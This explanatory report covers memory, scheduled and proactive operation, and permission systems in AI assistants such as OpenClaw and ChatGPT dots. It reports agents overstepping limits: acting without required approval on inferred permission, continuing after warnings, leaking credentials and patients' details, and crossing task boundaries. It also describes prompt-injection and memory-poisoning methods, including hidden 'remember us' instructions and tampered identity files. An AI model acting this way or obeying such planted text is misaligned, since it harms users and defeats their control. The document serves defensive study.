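The most obvious benefit of memory is that people don't have to repeat themselves. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the examples of a teacher whose lessons last 50 minutes and a café owner who wants help with a social media post. Memory saves each of them a paragraph of explanation per conversation. It helps more with longer projects, because a user who has to recall months of decisions will leave some out. Forgetting can also do harm, for instance if an assistant suggests a recipe containing an ingredient that the user said last week they were allergic to.

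Memory can also help an assistant recognize danger that isn't apparent in a single conversation. A question about medication may look ordinary unless the assistant knows that the same person talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about such warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

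Those percentages measure improvement rather than how often the model responded safely, so they don't show how many dangerous cases it still missed. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some may be false, and on a very sensitive subject. OpenAI distinguishes safety summaries from its memory feature, and switching Memory off doesn't stop limited uses of context for safety. Technically, both work the same way, since software stores information about a person and later adds it to the model's input.

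### Errors and planted instructions that last

A successful prompt injection ends with the conversation unless the assistant has memory. The injected text can then be saved as a note, which the software keeps supplying to the assistant after the original web page or email is gone. Jin and colleagues point out that errors and sensitive data can persist in the same way, and can spread between channels or users who share an OpenClaw installation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such memory "silently authoritative" because the assistant later treats a passing remark as established knowledge.

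Companies have already tried to exploit assistants' memory for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that told the visitor's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many assistants complied. If an assistant did comply, its user would have little reason to connect a product recommendation with a button they had clicked months earlier.

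Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed test of tampering with a live assistant, reported in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files, using their own accounts and Stripe's test mode. Their 12 scenarios covered leaks of private data and actions that are hard to reverse, such as issuing refunds or deleting emails. They tested each scenario with the assistant's stored state intact, and again after tampering with one of three parts (its knowledge, its identity files or its skills, which are add-on instructions and programs). In most cases the tampering and the later request took place in separate sessions. They ran each of four models through 88 cases five times. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant carried out the harmful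 action without stopping to ask.

Attacks had an average success rate of 24.6% when the assistant's state was intact. The rate rose to 74.4% after tampering with its knowledge, 64.3% with its identity and 68.3% with its skills. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but its rate still rose from 10.0% to between 33.1% and 55.4%.

The researchers sent the tampering prompts to the assistant themselves, so the study measures what happens after hostile material reaches it, not how often a stranger manages to deliver such material. It also covers only one platform and models from early 2026. The comparison with unaltered files is still informative, because the same models behaved much more safely with them.

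A possible defence is to make the assistant wait for its owner's approval before changing its knowledge or identity files. When Wang and colleagues gave it that instruction, the share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the share of legitimate updates that went through also fell, from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. Some of the blocked updates would presumably have gone through once the owner agreed, so the main drawback may be frequent approval requests rather than a memory that can't be updated. OpenClaw's current documentation describes another approach, which is to record where each memory came from and keep untrusted material from being loaded or consolidated automatically. This may stop a note planted by a web page, but not one that an attacker has tricked the owner into saving.

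### Profiles that build up

Memories that are harmless individually can together reveal intimate details about a user. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the memories, and psychological information such as fears, desires and beliefs in 52%. One memory records a user's fear of failure in career decisions. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details such as health information unless the user asked, yet 35% of the participants had health information in their saved memories. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of legal categories.

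A profile can also make an assistant's answers worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models for sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when a one-paragraph profile matching the user in the question came directly before the question. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect weakened when 32,000 tokens of other text separated the profile from the question. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement in several models but found no such increase in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building profiles.

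Long use of an assistant may also change people, whether or not the assistant has memory. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 participants seek advice from a language model daily for five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. Five days is short compared with how long a ChatGPT profile lasts, but the result is a reason not to attribute every change over months of use to memory.

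### Drift without a new model

Memory can make an assistant less safe even if nobody attacks it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant in a medical practice that has stored accurate notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. When another diabetic patient asks an innocent question about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and includes the first patient's details in its reply.

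Such failures can also occur without memory. When the researchers ran an email assistant through a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, violations piled up over time whether or not the assistant had memory. The emails themselves were becoming more sensitive as Enron approached collapse. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. They built a store from the first 200 interactions, froze it, and asked 40 test questions, then did the same with 400 interactions, and so on. They counted a failure as memory-induced if the reply was unsafe, the same model answered safely without memory, and the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved note.

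The rate of such failures generally rose as the memory store grew. In two invented settings, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, it reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old material. It stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that used only recent exchanges. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original wording, because a summary can merge facts from separate cases. The trend remained when the order of the interactions was shuffled, so the accumulated content seems to matter more than its sequence. The researchers had picked questions likely to cause failures, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter them. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

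OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, were also tested with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes in memory. The more of these harmless notes there were, the more often the assistant exposed passwords or similar credentials while following a workflow it had saved earlier. This happened in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no assistant ever flagged the problem.

Stored preferences can also distort actions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied the values that models fill in when they call tools. An assistant that remembers its user's thrift might, for example, choose the cheapest courier for a client's urgent documents. The harness would still treat the call as valid, because a cheap courier is a permitted choice. In 105 scenarios that the researchers had refined to provoke this fault, the eight models filled in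 degraded values at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral.

Software can catch some of this before the model replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the retrieved notes with the question and looks for mismatches, such as a different person's name. It caught 97% to 98% of the memory-induced violations, but judging by its overall scores, around half of its warnings were false alarms. A false alarm need not do much harm if the harness responds by leaving out the suspicious note or answering without memory.

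### Testing a used account

When a developer tests a new model on a fresh account, the assistant has no stored memories. The results describe its behavior well on the first day of use, but less well as memories accumulate. Two accounts on the same version can behave differently, and one account's behavior can change between releases. This complicates any law that relies on an assessment made before the product went on sale.

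Developers could test for this with the fixed questions and frozen stores that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that evaluations also cover resistance to planted memories, leaks of private data, the effects of outdated notes, and whether an attack in one session still affects the next. Testers would need accounts with months of realistic history, including the notes that an assistant adds during background work and no user reads. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changes how memory works, even if the model stays the same.

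## Schedules, event triggers and always-on operation

An assistant that consolidates its notes overnight works without a message from its user. The model can't start this work itself, because a language model runs only when software calls it. When an assistant seems to act on its own initiative, a clock or a notice from another service has triggered the harness to send the model an input.

In a chat, each run starts from the message the user has just typed. An unattended run may start instead from an instruction the user wrote weeks ago, perhaps together with an email that has just arrived. The tool loop then works as usual, but nobody may be reading the output.

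### Five ways to start a run

| What starts the run | What the assistant sees | Whose authority it acts on | Who is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set time | A saved instruction | The user's, given when they set the task | Often the user, who expects a result |
| A recurring schedule | The same instruction each time | The user's, possibly given months ago | The user at first, perhaps nobody later |
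| A monitor that checks for change | The instruction and the current state of a page or inbox | The user's, for one thing to watch | Nobody, unless it reports a change |
| An event in a connected service | The instruction and the new email or message | The user's, but an outsider may choose the moment | Nobody, until a result arrives |
| A heartbeat, which wakes the assistant to look for work | A general prompt, a task list and recent context | The user's, through a broad permission | Nobody, unless the assistant reports something |

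Configuration D checks for a new internet bill on a recurring schedule. Suppose its user moves house in June and forgets about the task. In July the assistant may draft a complaint about a connection the user no longer needs. The user authorised the task, but the saved instruction doesn't show that the reason for it has gone. An expiry date would help, as would a message every few months asking whether to continue the task.

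A monitor and an event trigger can do the same job with very different numbers of runs. A monitor that checks for the bill every hour runs about 720 times a month to find one email, and finds it half an hour late on average. With an event trigger, the email service notifies the assistant when the message arrives, and the assistant runs once. Monitors are still useful where no service sends such notifications, for instance when the assistant needs to notice that something hasn't happened. Anthropic's Claude Tag, which works in the public channels of the workplace chat service Slack, can follow up on forgotten threads and tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Colleagues in the channel can see what it posts, so it has more potential observers than most unattended assistants.

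An event trigger gives outsiders some control over when the assistant runs. Anyone who knows the user's email address may be able to start a run and supply part of its input. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user describes which updates to follow, and the connected account must have access to the event and to any information the task uses. This requirement keeps the assistant from using data its user couldn't access, but it wouldn't block a hostile email in the user's own inbox.

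The heartbeat gives the assistant the most freedom, because its prompt doesn't have to specify a task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in OpenClaw in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. A timer sends the model a prompt, which the model processes much like a message from the user. The model reads a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, which lists things to check, and can call tools to read email or work on a longer project. If it finds nothing that needs the user's attention, it replies with a fixed code word, and the software discards the reply. The chat window also hides the prompt and the tool calls by default, so the user sees no sign that this heartbeat ran.

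A personal assistant usually acts through its user's accounts, however the run starts. People who receive its emails may not be able to tell that the user wasn't at the keyboard. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes a different arrangement, which OpenAI has previewed for companies. An employer gives a specialist agent its own identity and credentials for a single job, such as processing invoices. The company can then distinguish the agent's actions from those of its staff in its records.

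### From scheduled tasks to dots

In June 2026 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a hub for managing scheduled tasks. In August it extended scheduling to free accounts and gave paid accounts the Gmail, Slack and GitHub triggers. On 29 September it began letting any supported plugin start a task through MCP when something changes in the connected app.

Anthropic took a similar path. Its *Release notes* (2026) list recurring browser tasks in its Chrome extension in November 2025 and scheduled tasks in Cowork, its agent for office work, in February 2026. Cowork first ran on the user's own computer. In July Anthropic began moving it to remote machines, where scheduled tasks "run with no device online". This is more convenient, but closing the laptop no longer stops the assistant.

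Dots arrived on the same day as the wider event triggers. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has a cloud computer with its own browser, and that the user can open the computer at any time to see what the dot is doing. A dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and, with permission, can also work on the user's laptop. In *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, OpenAI promises that dots will work towards the user's goals 24 hours a day. A dot that works around the clock will inevitably do much of its work unobserved.

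When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". According to Riley, its connections to the user's apps are read-only during this time, so it can't send messages or change anything in them. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. A classification based only on who approves each action would treat this invoice the same as one the tester had requested, even though the dot chose the task.

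A dot that texts can exchange messages only with its user, so strangers can't text it instructions. Email may be harder to protect. Keverenge reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that users can copy them into conversations. Other people in a conversation could then write text that the dot reads, unless OpenAI restricts whose messages it accepts.

OpenAI first released dots to Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that it started there because dots use a lot of computing power and because a small release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. On 2 December OpenAI added dots to the $20 Plus plan at no extra charge, which it said more efficient models had made possible. High computing costs also discourage a company from waking an assistant every few minutes for little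 reason, but this deterrent weakens as models get cheaper to run.

The December release also brought dots to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where Pro users could not use them at launch. OpenAI now offers them there on Plus, Pro and both Business plans, and has switched them on by default for Enterprise customers, who previously had to turn them on. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This can happen without a new email to trigger it, so the dot has to remember the purchase and keep checking the price.

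### Muse and Claude Duet

Meta released Muse in the United States three weeks before the release of dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". It runs on Muse Secure VM, a dedicated computer with its own browser, and works across the apps a person uses daily. Meta also says that Muse learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to its user, which suggests that it processes memories as well as tasks in the background. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that a second agent, Sentinel, checks that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval. Muse opened first to iPhone and Android users. Most uses are free, and Meta sells subscriptions to heavier users.

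Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet, "a new app where Claude works as a proactive agent". It is a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers, so it is at an earlier stage than the other two. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, reported on 3 December that neither Muse nor Duet had yet reached European consumers.

The three companies launched proactive assistants within about six weeks. The assistants differ in price and availability, and a reader cannot tell from the word "proactive" how often each one runs or what it reads. Those details affect risk, because each run is another chance for the assistant to encounter hostile or misleading text.

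### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

An assistant with a heartbeat every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, or 35,040 times a year, so even a very small failure rate can cause many failures.

If each attack the assistant reads has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In OpenAI's internal test of GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers dots, 0.21% of indirect prompt injections succeeded. At that rate, with one attack a day for a year, the formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.9979³⁶⁵, or about 54%. To keep the yearly risk down to 1%, p would have to be about 0.0028%, some 76 times lower.

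Here n is the number of attacks the assistant reads, which may be far smaller than the number of runs because many heartbeats will find nothing new in the inbox. If one run in a thousand encountered an attack, the assistant would read about 35 a year, and the risk over that year would be 7%. If every heartbeat encountered one, the risk would reach 18% on the first day. Estimating the actual risk requires knowing how often real users receive attacks.

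The result also depends heavily on the value of p. Gray Swan's tests of the same model found an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the chance per attempt would be about 0.59%, and one attack a day would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. Both values of p describe how often the model fails. Other safeguards in the product may still block the harmful action, so the yearly risk of actual harm should be lower.

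The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. If 0.21% of attacks always worked on a particular model and the rest never did, an attacker who picked one at random and sent it every day for a year would have a 0.21% chance of success. Picking a new attack at random each day would raise that chance to 54%. More generally, if some attackers or accounts have a higher p than others but the average stays at 0.21%, the chance of at least one success in a year is below 54%.

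Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can reword it, so p may rise with each try. A message the assistant read on Monday may still be in its context on Friday and make a second message more believable. In Wang and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw, tampering with stored knowledge tripled the success rate of later attacks. Failures can also be linked across users, because an attack that works on one dot may work on thousands of others that use the same model. Many accounts could then fail in the same week.

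### When a heartbeat changes later answers

This arithmetic covers only attacks that give the assistant instructions. Zhang and colleagues studied a subtler problem, in which the assistant reads a false statement in the background and later repeats it as fact. The statement contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious ones may miss it.

OpenClaw's heartbeat normally runs in the same session as the user's chat, so whatever the assistant reads in the background goes into the transcript it uses to answer the user. When a user asks for a search, the answer will probably link to its source, which the user can check. But the assistant may later repeat a claim it read during a heartbeat without giving the source, as if it were something it already knew.

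The researchers tested this on MissClaw, an isolated copy they built of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. They planted false posts on nine topics. Three recommended versions of real software packages with known security flaws, three promoted the riskier of two invented cryptocurrency services, and three cited academic papers that don't exist. Five OpenClaw agents, all running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities, read the posts during a heartbeat. Each agent then received a related task that didn't mention MissClaw. Another instance of Haiku judged whether the posts had misled the agent, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

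In the first experiment, the agents received the task immediately, in the same session. When the post seemed to come from a moderator and every comment agreed with it, it misled the agents in 47% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 17% for the agent with a sceptical personality to 61% for the bold one. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's rank, which is worrying because an attacker can create several accounts more easily than become a moderator. Giving the agents web search reduced the average only to 44%. Searching was optional, and the agents sometimes trusted the post even after searching.

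The other two experiments tested whether the false claims could outlast the session. After the heartbeat, the agents did some unrelated tasks, and then the user asked them to save what they had learned. The researchers started a new session before setting the test task. In one experiment the agents had read only the planted post. In the other they browsed a feed in which one post in 20 was false, while OpenClaw trimmed older material from the context as usual. These are the results without web search:

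| The user's request to save | Planted post only: claim saved | Planted post only: later misled | One false post in 20: claim saved | One false post in 20: later misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request naming the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

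The mixed feed is closer to normal use, and its rates of misled answers are much lower. Web search reduced the highest rate further, from 17.8% to 11.1%. In the experiment with only the planted post, search reduced the highest rate from 75.6% to 42.2%. Search helped more here than in the first experiment, but many answers were still wrong.

In these tests, the heartbeat alone did no lasting damage, because false claims reached long-term memory only after a user made an ordinary request to save. The user did not know what the assistant had been reading. An assistant that consolidates its memory automatically might save such claims without being asked.

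The percentages are rough because they appear to come from only 45 runs per setting, one for each combination of five agents and nine topics, so 17.8% would be eight runs. The study tested one small model on a version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February would remove heartbeats that found nothing from the transcript but keep those that found something. The result may not apply to dots, whose internal design could differ. But read-only access during proactive research would not by itself prevent this kind of error, because the agent picks up the false claim by reading.

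Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the source of each memory, showing users more of what happens during heartbeats, and running heartbeats in a separate context. They did not test these remedies. Separation would have a drawback, because the shared session lets the assistant connect its background work with the conversation. If the user said yesterday that they had cancelled their internet contract, an assistant without access to that chat during heartbeats might search overnight for a cheaper plan.

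## Permissions, approvals and checks on long-running work

Nobody can supervise an assistant all night, so the user and the developer have to decide in advance what it may do unsupervised. ChatGPT gives them four kinds of control.

| Control | What it settles | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| App access | Which accounts the assistant can reach, and whether it can change things there | Mostly ordinary software |
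| Confirmation policy | Which actions the assistant must ask about | Mostly the model, which follows the policy as an instruction |
| User-set rules | The user's own limits and exceptions | The model, the harness or both, depending on the product |
| Action review | Whether one proposed action may go ahead | A second model |

The company that runs an app sets the outer limit on ChatGPT's access to it. When a user connects Gmail, for example, no ChatGPT setting can exceed Google's permissions. Within that limit, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks even before it reads anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes, and "Allow all actions" removes the prompts. The standard account-wide menu leaves out this last option, but it may be available for individual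 apps. Actions may need extra review if they can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase.

Confirmation policies differ in how much they cover. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its Work agent asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. OpenAI's workspace agents, which organisations set up for their staff, also ask before every change by default, but whoever configures the agent can set some apps to "Never ask". Dots have a separate policy because they start work unprompted and keep going for longer. Among other things, it restricts them from dealing with outside agents unless the user has explicitly requested it.

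A policy of this kind works only if the model asks when it should. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in 2025, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considered an underestimate. The rate was 99.9% or 100% for payments, high-stakes messages and changes to sharing permissions.

### One request through the layers

One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that requests a refund after a television drops in price. Suppose the shop accepts claims by email, and the user has set Gmail to "Allow read actions" and added a rule that the dot must show them any message to a shop. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls such preferences Custom Rules.

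The dot searches Gmail for the receipt, which it may do without asking. It then needs the order number from the shop's website, so it asks to sign in with a saved password. The user approves, and the dot copies the number. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), dots gained the ability to sign in to websites on 2 December, and a password stored in 1Password stays hidden from the model.

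Next, the dot drafts the claim. The Gmail setting, the confirmation policy and the user's rule all require it to ask before sending the email. A second model compares the draft with what the user has authorised. It might reject a draft that attaches a whole bank statement when the receipt would be enough. ChatGPT then shows the user a card with the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow this one email, or allow future low-risk actions from the same account. Some users also get an "Always allow" button.

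The email passes four checks, but the login is less well protected. Xcelcor explains that a dot stays signed in until the session expires. A single approval therefore gives the dot access to the shop's website for anything it does later in that session. If it then tried to change the delivery address, the Gmail setting would not apply. Only the confirmation policy and the reviewer could stop it, and both depend on a model's judgment.

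Withdrawing permission can also be harder than giving it. Changing an app's setting in ChatGPT doesn't disconnect the app. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that old sessions of Claude Cowork kept their access to the user's folders, and they found no way to revoke it within the app. When they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. Its stated reason was that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

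### When people stop reading the requests

An approval protects the user only if the user reads and understands the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its programming agent. By itself, this figure is weak evidence that users approve requests without reading or understanding them, since most of the commands were probably safe.

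Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. But fatigue can't explain why they let through about five in six dangerous commands early in a session. Many of them probably couldn't tell from the prompt that the command was dangerous. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automated review the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

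Permission prompts are often vague. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the rarer kinds of request come with the most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit. The most common kind appears as a single line of raw command text.

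Sometimes even a clear description of an action isn't enough for the user to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, sharing a folder called "Receipts" with a shop sounds harmless unless the user knows that the dot put their bank statements in it an hour earlier.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of the file reports, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes confining the agent to a sandbox as a safer way to avoid prompts, but each new ability then needs configuring.

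Writing rules in advance may protect users less than approving each action does. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user wanted. Some participants approved actions one by one, some had an automated reviewer, and others first wrote four rules. Among the first 94 valid participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval did. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 10 to 40 points, because only 16 of these people had written rules, but the result was similar after Yan recruited more participants.

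When an overreaching action reached a prompt, people approved it 40.3% of the time under individual approval and 66.8% of the time if they had written rules. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which actions led to a prompt. Even so, a user who adds Custom Rules to a dot shouldn't assume they can review the remaining requests less carefully.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what a user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may have been tired. They also recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. For example, a user who declines one email to the shop may want a politer draft, or may not want the refund at all.

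### When the user is asleep

In 2025, ChatGPT agent had a watch mode for sensitive websites such as banks, which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. A dot can't work overnight under this rule.

If nobody answers an agent's request for permission, the safest response is to wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause rather than proceed. But the television's price may go back up by morning, and a user who wakes to a dozen requests may approve them all in a hurry. A dot could reduce the number of requests by continuing with work that needs no permission and by grouping related requests into one plan.

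Some evidence suggests that people take plans more seriously than individual commands. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that they read the plans. Yan's finding about rules doesn't necessarily apply to plans, because a plan covers one known task, while a rule has to cover tasks nobody has thought of yet.

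### A second model as reviewer

Automated review avoids human fatigue by having a model decide whether to approve an action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version OpenAI built for Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox. If it tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate model approves or denies the action based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. The model gives reasons for a denial so the agent can look for a safer approach. The software stops the run after repeated denials.

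In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have caused an interruption under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found an alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The separation helps because the main model has to finish the task and can treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the action. On artificial test cases, the reviewer correctly denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections, but only 90.3% of overeager actions by the agent, such as irreversible deletions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewer and that it offers no guarantee. It also doesn't review actions inside the sandbox.

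OpenAI adapted the reviewer for dots and tested it on 180 cases. It took records of its employees' dots and had GPT-6 Astra edit them so that one action became forbidden, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. The reviewer did well overall but somewhat less well where it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. That weakness matters for configuration E because its standing permissions will often be ambiguous. For example, permission to "switch to a cheaper plan" may or may not cover a plan with a two-year contract.

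Reviewing models also make an assistant harder to understand. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended to offer either frequent permission prompts or a reviewing model that the user could barely inspect or control. They also surveyed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers and found none that fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement by ordinary code, although they think such a system is feasible.

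### How dots performed in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI published its safety tests of dots on launch day, in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card. The main results from OpenAI are these:

| Test | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a busy inbox | 100 runs of 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks | No successes among 16,600 attack emails |
| One attack email, refined after each attempt | 100 chains with 2,638 attempts | No successes |
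| Misleading notifications | 151 tasks | No misaligned behaviour |
| Changed scope or permission during a task | 49 episodes | 45 handled correctly |
| Keeping to each task's limits | A first and last task with 5 or 10 others between them | Moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with 5, 19.7% with 10 |
| Stopping after a warning | GPT-6 Astra with different time and reasoning budgets | Carried on in 15.0% to 17.4% of runs |
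| Realistic office work | Cases selected because they were likely to go wrong | Severe misalignment in 0.84% |

### What no failures in 100 runs can prove

In the inbox test, the attacker was a version of GPT-Red that knew the dots' confirmation policy and available tools. It tried to make the dots reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. No attack succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero.

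If attackers succeed in a fraction p of such runs, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 3%, so the test can't rule out a success rate of up to about 3% per run at the usual 95% confidence level. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit after n independent runs with no successes is about 3/n.

Using n = 16,600 would give a limit of about 0.02% per email, but only if the attacks were independent. The 166 attacks in one run were not, because they came from the same attacker and reached the same dot. A dot that has recognised ten attacks may be more suspicious of the eleventh, especially in an inbox where every third message is hostile. The test with a single, repeatedly refined email partly addresses this problem, because each attempt met a dot that had seen none of the earlier attacks, and all 2,638 attempts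 failed.

The result is still encouraging. At the 0.21% success rate from OpenAI's test of the model alone, 16,600 attacks would have produced about 35 successes. The confirmation policy may account for part of the improvement, though the attacks and tasks also differed. Someone receiving one attack a day would take five and a half months to receive 166. Even if an attack succeeded in 3% of such periods, the risk over a year would be about 6%, compared with 54% in the earlier calculation. This assumes that real attackers are no better than GPT-Red, which OpenAI had also used in training Astra.

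Human testers from inside and outside OpenAI posed as colleagues or online marketplaces. They failed to get dots to send data to outside addresses, but they found problems in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. OpenAI acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain. Exploiting them typically took considerable preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

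### Changing limits and long service

Dots correctly handled 45 of the 49 episodes with a change, including all 17 in which the user's permission explicitly changed. The four it handled incorrectly involved some ambiguity about what was allowed. Because the samples are small, even 17 successes out of 17 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18% by the rule of three, which would be far too high when a user withdraws access to a bank account.

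The test that ran a series of tasks in one persistent environment is the most informative about long use. The limits often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to work out the current ones from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document, more than doubled when the number of intervening tasks rose from five to ten.

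Some increase is inevitable, because more tasks give more chances for a violation. If each task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve. The observed rate of 19.7% is higher, which could mean that a dot becomes more likely to cross boundaries as its history grows, though the difference could also be due to chance. OpenAI got better results in the longer series when it also set an explicit reasoning budget. OpenAI says a reasonable user may not strongly object to these violations. But their severity depends on what information is carried between tasks. The medical assistant in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study revealed one patient's details to another in this way.

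Allowing more time did not have this effect. OpenAI gave Astra simulated time budgets of 4 minutes, 30 minutes, 4 hours and one year, along with a clock and a way to wait. Astra carried on despite a warning in 17.2% of runs at 4 minutes and 15.0% at one year. OpenAI notes that Astra used less simulated time at the one-year setting, so the lower figure may reflect less work rather than greater compliance. The 17.4% in the table comes from a run at maximum reasoning effort.

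Simulating a year moves the clock forward, but the dot doesn't accumulate the memories, half-finished projects and forgotten permissions that it would in a year of use. The two tests suggest that a dot's boundaries loosen with the number of tasks it has done, not with the time it has available. The longest series had twelve tasks, which an active user might assign in a week.

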